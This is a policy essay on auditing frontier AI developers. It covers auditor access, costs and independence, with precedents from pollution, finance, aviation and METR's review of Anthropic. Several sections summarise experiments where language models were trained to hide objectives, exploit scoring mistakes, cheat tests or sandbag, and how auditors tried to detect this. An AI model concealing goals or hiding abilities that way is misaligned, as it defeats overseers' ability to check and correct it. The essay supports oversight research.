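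Internal documents can show whether the published results make the model look better than it is. For example, a company might publish only the tests it ran with safeguards on, which would make the model look less dangerous than it would be once somebody bypassed them. But an auditor could learn what happened to Ostrel's filter in the spring only from the logs and the engineer.

Auditing internally deployed models requires the highest level of access because an auditor may not know they exist. Brundage and colleagues propose compute accounting, in which auditors compare a company's computing power with the uses it declares. A gap might mean a hidden training run or just bad records. The method is technically difficult, and Brundage and colleagues expect less thorough audits to rely on what the company declares.

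Writers often divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but disagree on the boundaries. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning outside all three categories, along with documents and source code. Access to a model's written reasoning is black-box in one scheme and grey-box in another. A contract that promises "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute over what it covers, and a law does better to list what the auditor may do, as the EU's implementing regulation does.

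The time auditors get matters as much as the depth of their access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. But a longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime and release a different version from the one the evaluators tested.

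### Experiments that vary the auditor's access

Researchers can test how much access helps auditors by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, taught a model about a list of mistakes made by the programs that score a model's answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of them. The model learned to do whatever it believed those programs would score highly, and to conceal this.

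Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had only an API, did not.

This result is the best-known evidence for deep access, but one unsuccessful team doesn't prove much. The winners also had both the model's weights and its training data, which included documents describing the scoring mistakes. A team could therefore find important clues by searching text, without understanding anything about the weights. A real developer's training data is unlikely to contain such an explanation.

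In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to keep a secret: a word, a coded instruction, or the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess the secret using various techniques. Looking inside the secret-keeping models helped consistently, but the most effective technique was prefilling, a black-box method in which the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply and lets the model complete it.

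*AuditBench* tested this on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. They had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best black-box tools. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

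The agent often had the evidence but didn't understand it, much as the inspector at Davis-Besse saw the rust without understanding what it meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A white-box tool picked up internal signals about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same access, since this agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model now well behind the best.

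*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found black-box methods much less reliable. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and another team had to identify which ones. The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They caught one of the two sandbaggers but missed the other and accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly.

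Training on a single correct example of the task was enough to restore the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't reliably show that a model had been sandbagging. But a regulator that wants to know whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't necessarily need to know whether the model was hiding the ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained to sandbag, like theirs, may be easier to restore than models that learned to do it on their own. Training on other tasks didn't work, so the auditor also needs at least one correct answer to the dangerous question.

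These experiments suggest that using a model as a customer would is a poor way to audit it, but they don't show that white-box access is always better than black-box access. Prefilling a reply, continuing raw text and writing the user's side of the conversation are all black-box methods, but an ordinary API may not allow them. A law that gives auditors "API access" could therefore exclude the tools that worked best in two of these experiments. The law should explicitly name these methods and fine-tuning.

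The experiments also leave out most of what an audit of a company would examine. Everything the auditors had to find was hidden in the models. They did not have to find out whether an engineer had switched off a filter, and they could not interview engineers.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and breadth in their four AI Assurance Levels. The costs in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

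| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can find | What she can still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | An API to several versions, with safeguards on or off; reasoning text; a few documents and key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
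| 2: moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs; records of decisions; interviews across the company | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | The internals of all models; training data; internal messages about safety; the right to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
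| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 auditor would almost certainly miss Ostrel's six weeks. At level 2, she might find them if her sample included the filter's log or if she interviewed the right engineer. At level 3, she would probably notice the change soon after it happened if the monitoring covered the filter.

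Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. "Most advanced" could, for example, mean any company that had released or built a system within three months of the best during the past year. They expected level 2 to become practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might become practical by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, but only with a lot of investment. Level 4 is meant for situations like an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

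The recommendation makes sense for routine audits but fits less well when a regulator orders an audit because it suspects something. A level 2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving her, and a regulator with evidence that contradicts Ostrel's answer has good reason to doubt that assumption. The regulator doesn't need years of monitoring, but it does need something like a level 3 auditor's right to examine anything, limited to one filter and a few months. The four levels tend to increase depth and breadth together, while a suspicious regulator often wants to examine something small in depth.

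Charnock and colleagues offer a simpler rule, which ties the depth of access to how much a model has changed. They would use black-box access for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in ability, and white-box access for a very large jump or when the release decision depends on the result. Their three levels cover only access to the model and information about it. The rule would save effort on routine updates, but somebody has to judge the size of the jump before the evaluation, when the developer knows the most about it.

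At any level of access, an auditor needs a way to respond when the company refuses a request. Brundage and colleagues propose that she draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, if the company refuses access without a good reason. For example, if Ostrel won't show her the filter's log, her report shouldn't assume that the filter was on.

### Deep access without handing over the weights

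Developers worry that whatever an auditor can see may leak, and there is a precedent. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes the case. The report, from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws on the views of 39 experts, and Google supported the project.

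Hurel and colleagues rate seven types of access against risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure, and find some risk in all seven. Even someone who can only query a model may be able to train a copy on its answers or learn how to get around its safeguards. They rate the risk of theft as high when someone can read a model's internals. Access to change the internals is the riskiest type, because an intruder could use it to remove safeguards or plant a hidden behaviour.

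This rating is probably not a strong reason to avoid fine-tuning, which is one of the most useful things an auditor can do. Tampering is dangerous mainly if the altered model reaches users, so most of the danger goes away if the auditor works on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards. Hurel and colleagues recommend a sealed-off environment for this work.

The LLaMA leak is also a poor argument against deep access in general, because Meta had let the weights leave its control. Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can do white-box work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. There are several ways to arrange this:

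- **Remote access.** The auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers, which carry them out on the real model and return only the results.
- **A practice model.** She writes and corrects her tests on a mock model and mock data that she can see in full. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real ones.
- **An on-site room.** She works directly with the model at the developer's offices, on a monitored machine, and takes no copy away. This gives her more freedom than remote access, but she has to travel.
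- **A secure enclave.** Protected hardware runs her test on the model without showing her the weights or showing the developer her test. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but Brundage and colleagues knew only of trials on small models that weren't in commercial use.

Remote access needs careful design because, although a small subset of the weights is probably harmless to share, certain combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct much more. A developer will therefore sometimes have a legitimate objection to a particular request. Casper and colleagues want a procedure for settling such disputes. In a compulsory audit, the developer should not decide the outcome.

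A company can hand over documents and logs in stages. Ostrel might first give the auditor a list of every change to the filter, without customers' names. If the spring entry looked odd, she could read the full record, perhaps with only one or two members of her team present, and then talk to the engineer. This protects a lot of information that the audit turns out not to need. But Ostrel prepares the list and could leave out the entry that would have led her to the next stage. Random checks of the original records would help too.

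Many of the controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend are ordinary good practice, such as hardware security keys and accounts that expire automatically, but others would cause trouble in a compulsory audit. They suggest that developers review evaluators' queries and approve access on a need-to-know basis, whereas Brundage and colleagues want to prevent the developer from watching the tests. The recommendations differ partly because the RUSI framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. A regulator has to consider that the developer may want to outwit it, in addition to the risk that evaluators may be careless with secrets.

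None of these arrangements can make an auditor forget what they have seen, so one who works for several developers might unintentionally pass a useful idea from one to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

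## Who carries out the audit, who chooses them and who pays

With good access, an auditor can find out that Ostrel's filter was off for six weeks. She then has to report it, even if someone important would prefer that she didn't. Her risk in doing so depends on who hired her, who pays her and who can replace her.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can get rid of her | Example |
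| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government staff | The agency | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The agency and the politicians above it | Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act |
| Experts appointed by the regulator | The regulator | The regulator, or the company on its orders | The regulator | The European Commission's outside experts |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | The developer, by switching; the regulator, by revoking the licence | IVOs under the FRONTIER Act |
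| A firm hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | Auditors under the White House accord |

Who controls the money matters more than who provides it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but a reactor owner who dislikes an inspector can't hire a different one. If the company that pays also chooses the auditor, auditors have to compete for its approval.

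### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on this also comes from Gujarat, where the researchers who studied the regulator's own inspections ran an experiment on private auditors. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

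Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. The new arrangement lasted two years and had five parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditors, so no money came from the plant.
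3. The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
4. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
5. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched these back-checks earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

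At the plants that still hired their own auditors, many of the reported readings were false. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, and 73 percent had readings just below it. When the colleges measured the same pollutant, 59 percent of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

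The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both arrangements at once reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired them than at plants that had, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better firms signing up for the experiment.

The plants also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed what a plant did if the regulator was likely to act on them, and, as with its own inspections, the regulator took severe action mainly against the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was only slightly over.

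The fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if a few extreme readings are capped, and only water pollution clearly improved. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped at plants under the new arrangement just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this pay mattered, but that comparison wasn't randomised.

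### What could work with six developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A frontier AI regulator might deal with six developers and four qualified auditors, all of whom know each other.

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. If an audit costs $1 million, auditing six developers once a year would cost $6 million. A levy on companies that have each spent over $1 billion on AI could easily raise that.

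Random assignment would work less well but still be useful. If two of the four auditors have recently worked for Ostrel, the lottery is between the other two, and Ostrel still can't pick the friendlier one. Auditors need months to learn how a frontier developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases, so three years might be sensible. The lottery doesn't help if the auditor also hopes to sell Ostrel other services, or needs its goodwill to get early access to models for her research.

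A flat fee is harder to make work, because one developer may have far more models and staff to examine than another, and the auditor earns more per hour by stopping early. The regulator could set a budget for each audit instead.

A second team could back-check each audit by repeating a random fifth of the tests and log checks, using the hashes to confirm that it had the same model and records. If the first auditor had falsified three results, the second team would have a 49 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. With ten falsified results, the chance would be 89 percent.

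This works for facts, such as whether the filter was on in April, but not for judging whether Ostrel's safeguards are good enough, because the second team's view on that is only another opinion. Auditors who earned more by agreeing with the second team would learn to predict its opinion.

A regulator could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which the authority secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. The regulator could tell Ostrel to switch off its filter for a dummy customer during the audit. If the auditor doesn't report it, she was careless or dishonest, and the regulator should know either way. Somebody at Ostrel would have to know about the test and might warn her, but the method doesn't need a large pool of auditors. Researchers have already tested auditors in a similar way by hiding objectives in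 models.

### Reviews that a regulator orders and a company pays for

Britain has the closest precedent for an audit that the regulator orders and the company pays for. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) require an independent review, by a "skilled person", of a bank, insurer or other financial firm whose activities concern it. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA always sets the scope and the firm always pays.

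The FCA ordered 31 of these reviews in the year to March 2026. It appointed the skilled person itself in five cases and let the firm do so in the other 26. When the firm chooses, the FCA has to approve the choice. FCA rules also require the firm's contract with the skilled person to let that person speak directly to the FCA, so the firm can't use a confidentiality clause to prevent this.

The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each, but the costs varied a lot. The FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026) puts the total for three insurance reviews at about £625,000, so the other 16 averaged about £2.9 million. A firm must pay even if the reviewer finds nothing wrong, and the regulator has little financial reason to keep the scope small. An AI law that copied section 166 should probably let the developer challenge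 an excessive bill.

The most useful feature for AI is that the regulator decides what the review covers. A regulator that had received a customer's complaint could order a review of the filter's records from March to May, even though Ostrel would no doubt prefer a review of how well its model refuses dangerous requests.

Letting the firm choose its reviewer is the weaker feature. Only 11 companies carried out the 31 reviews, and a consultancy that also advises banks may care more about the banks' business than about the FCA's occasional orders. The FCA's figures don't show whether reviewers chosen by firms are more lenient. But the FCA can always appoint a reviewer itself, so a firm that proposes an obviously lenient one risks losing the choice. The extra assessments in the July FRONTIER Act would have worked similarly, except that the bill didn't clearly let the regulator pick the verifier.

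### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. When a partner in Andersen's standards group objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

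Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but independent directors now hire them, not managers. An auditor can't sell most other services, including internal auditing, to a company it audits. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also wanted to force companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out of the act.

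The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from audit work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards.

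The PCAOB's inspectors select some of each firm's audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The table gives the share of inspected audits that failed this test at the four biggest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), whose clients make up about 80 percent of the American stock market by value. The figures up to 2024 are from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters, 2025), and the last is from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026).

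| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audits with too little evidence | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

Twenty years after Enron, and despite annual inspections, a quarter of the selected audits at the biggest firms still lacked enough evidence. This doesn't necessarily mean that the companies' accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

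The sudden improvement in 2025 is harder to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that an improvement this large would occur by chance only about once in 14,000 times. The article suggests that the inspectors, or the officials above them, became more lenient, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can also challenge draft inspection reports before publication, and the public never learns which findings were dropped.

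The auditors may have improved, or the board may have selected easier audits. According to Flook, the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had failure rates of 34 and 33 percent, so the inspectors hadn't stopped finding faults. But the board could still have been lenient with only the biggest firms. Gujarat's back-checkers could measure the smoke again, but the PCAOB has no equivalent measurement, so outsiders can't tell whether a change in its failure rate comes from the auditors or the inspectors.

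An AI version of the board would have the same difficulty, and politicians could replace its members in the same way. It would help if the board published the draft findings it later drops, with its reasons. By contrast, American law bars the PCAOB from publishing its criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that would make the largest auditors hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

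### The Boeing 737 MAX and the PIP implants

Aviation regulators go further and let a manufacturer's own employees do some of the regulator's work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of these employees to approve designs on its behalf. The FAA used to choose them and deal with them directly. By the time the 737 MAX was in development, Boeing chose them and they answered to Boeing's managers.

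The aircraft had new software that pushed its nose down if a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development, but important FAA officials didn't learn of the change. By November 2016 the FAA had made Boeing responsible for 79 of the 91 plans for showing that the aircraft met safety rules. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Congressional investigators later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

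A 2020 law let the FAA keep delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers' employees, but gave it the power to approve each of those employees and made it an offence for the manufacturer to interfere with their work. AI regulators will have to delegate too, because developers' own staff know the models best. The regulators need enough expertise to notice when a delegate's summary leaves out something important, such as a safeguard that changed after the first tests.

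In Europe, a maker of medical devices chooses and pays a private certifier called a notified body. The French breast-implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. For most of the 2000s, PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical-grade silicone, and several hundred thousand women received PIP implants. The EU's Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV had visited PIP eight times in ten years, always with notice, and had never examined its business records or tested the implants. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

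The court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply. TÜV's job was mainly to check PIP's quality system, and PIP had kept the system's paperwork in order. An auditor chosen and paid by the regulator would probably have missed the fraud too if given the same narrow task. Checking PIP's invoices for silicone might well have revealed it. EU rules now require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, which still leaves a dishonest manufacturer a lot of time between visits.

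### How the AI rules measure up

The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. A developer and its annual auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts of interest.

Even with the ban on payment by results, the developer can still hire a different auditor next year. Suppose Ostrel's auditor earns $1 million a year from the work and expects to keep it for another five years. Her contract obeys the ban because it pays the same this year whatever she writes. But if Ostrel replaces her for reporting the six weeks, she loses the $5 million she expected to earn. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive, and the threat of losing their certificates didn't overcome it. The bill could remove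 much of this incentive by giving auditors a fixed term and requiring the regulator's consent before a developer dismisses one.

IVOs would face stricter rules. They would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding sources. The regulator would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report bad news and is probably the best incentive in the bill.

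Revocation is harder to use when there are few IVOs. If there are only two and the regulator closes one, half the industry may have nobody to assess it. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after Andersen's collapse left four giant accounting firms. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling illegal tax shelters, and the government settled for $456 million instead of bringing a criminal case that might have left only three firms. An AI regulator would also need milder penalties, such as stopping an IVO from taking new clients. It could require another IVO to take over a failed one's work at short notice.

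The bill would also protect a licensed IVO from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, no sensible firm would take the job, because one mistake could bankrupt it. But with this much protection, a merely careless IVO risks little beyond its licence. A cap on damages would limit its losses in court without removing them.

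Neither set of rules includes a cooling-off period, though the regulator could add one for IVOs through its rules on conflicts of interest. The European Commission's experts can join a developer straight after an evaluation. Under Sarbanes-Oxley's cooling-off period, an audit firm can't audit a company whose top financial officers worked on that audit for the firm within the past year. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods in both directions between AI companies and auditors.

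The period after the audit arguably matters more than the period before it. A developer can pay an evaluator several times what a non-profit can, so the hope of a job offer may influence her more than any fee. Paying her to wait a year before joining the developer would be expensive, but being unable to trust her report would be worse.

### Who could do the work now

Gomez and colleagues divide audits of a developer into three kinds, which require different skills. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes AI safety specialists, who are scarce. Checking logs, access controls and incident response is closer to ordinary computer-security auditing. Reviewing who has the authority to stop a release is familiar work for auditors of company management. A competent accounting firm might therefore find the entry about Ostrel's filter more quickly than researchers who study deception in models.

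| Organisation | Where its money comes from | Strength | Main worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers; £100 million to start in 2023 | Technical staff and experience with unreleased models | Depends on developers' consent |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American taxpayers; its predecessor got up to $10 million in 2024 | Can draw on classified knowledge from other agencies | Small, and exposed to changes of policy |
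| METR | Donations | Tests of what models can do on their own | Needs developers' goodwill for access |
| Apollo Research | Began with donations; developers also commission evaluations | Tests for scheming and deception | Developers are also its customers |
| Large accounting firms | Fees from clients | Thousands of auditors used to confidential records | Business ties with developers |

METR and Apollo Research are small research organisations, with at most a few dozen staff each in 2025. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It received $17 million from a group of donors in 2024. By comparison, the PCAOB, which only checks other people's audits, has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, subject to the SEC's agreement (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget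 for 2027*).

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on the developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to test a model. If Ostrel can refuse to show METR its next model, METR could lose access by embarrassing Ostrel. A legal right of access would do more for METR's independence than another donation. METR also helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks, so it might have to judge a document that follows its own advice.

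Some accounting firms have commercial ties to the developers they might audit. PwC became a reseller of OpenAI's products in 2024, and Deloitte agreed in 2025 to give Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 staff. A reseller earns more when the developer's product does well, so the FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests might exclude PwC from auditing OpenAI. Applied strictly, the ban could exclude most of the firms with enough staff to do the work. A regulator would have to decide whether merely buying a developer's product counts as a financial interest, since almost every firm now buys one.

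No single organisation has all the skills an audit needs and is also free of conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting, and the July bill would have let an IVO hire specialists for part of an assessment. The specialists would have been bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules, and the IVO would have remained responsible for the whole assessment. An accounting firm could check Ostrel's records while Apollo tested the model. One person would need to read both sets of results, because a change in the records may explain an odd test result.

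### Auditors inside the company

Developers can also use their own auditors. An internal audit department checks a company's controls and reports to its board instead of to the managers it audits. It can consist of employees, an outside firm or both. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages systemic risks adequately. Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could do this, though the Code doesn't require an internal audit department.

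Internal auditors have the best access. They already work at the company, which has vetted them, and their reports needn't leave it. An internal auditor at Ostrel who read the change log every month would have found the missing filter in April, while it was still off. She could also have asked whether the engineer had done the same for any other customer, a question no outsider would think of.

Gomez and colleagues find that outside firms raise fewer doubts about independence than internal auditors do, but more about security. Gomez and colleagues therefore prefer that a chief audit executive inside the company direct outside specialists, with only the insiders handling the most sensitive material. The audit's independence then depends on that executive, who is also an employee, and on whether the board or the chief executive sets her pay and can fire her. If the company's founder dominates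 the board, it may make little difference which of them has those powers.

Internal audit can mislead outsiders even when everyone involved is honest. The board approves the audit plan, so a year of favourable reports may mean only that the plan never included the filter. An outside auditor short of time will be tempted to rely on those reports. She should repeat some of the checks and ask which audits the chief audit executive proposed and the board rejected.

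## How far audits of AI developers have fallen short of full access

Internal auditors can read almost anything, but the public rarely learns what they find. In 2025 and 2026, several developers let outsiders see some of the same material and publish conclusions about it, although no law required this. The outsiders usually described their access, so we can compare it with what a full audit would need. One of the longest of these examinations took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026.

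### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps to build the next, a developer's models could improve faster than outsiders can examine them. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear goal.

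*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

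Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety. METR hadn't reached a conclusion, so outsiders don't know what it would have found. A company shouldn't be able to withdraw a question from a compulsory audit.

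In the main published measurement, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a score that combines many benchmarks. The 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall estimate, a factor of two, also rests on evidence it couldn't publish, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

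### What Anthropic redacted, and why

The published figures range so widely that the unpublished evidence matters a lot. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the subjects of the removed evidence: important intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

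Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive. The concern is serious, because a chart of which part of training had improved most would show a competitor where to spend its money, and if very fast progress is dangerous, helping competitors catch up is also a safety problem.

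But the same reason could justify removing almost any good evidence about acceleration, because evidence that explains the acceleration might help somebody copy it. Anthropic also made the decision alone. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The redactions matter most for the findings about the future. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A regulator deciding whether to act now would care about that finding more than almost any other, but outsiders can't check the analysis of bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted it. A second evaluator or a regulator could read the unredacted evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz was willing to accept the redactions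 in order to get the report at all, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

### The August report and the factor of two

METR also had the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private report that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

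The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. For a reader who knows about the threshold, "not yet by a factor of 2" is about the most reassuring way to describe 1.97 accurately.

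METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the report understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted assessment, read the public version as showing that Anthropic had crossed it.

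On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR's criticism may have contributed to this, but Anthropic had told investors earlier that month that it might meet the threshold very soon, so it could have reached that conclusion anyway.

### What voluntary access achieved

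No audit law in force would have produced this assessment. Illinois's audits haven't started. The European Commission can't compel interviews and may have no power over unreleased models.

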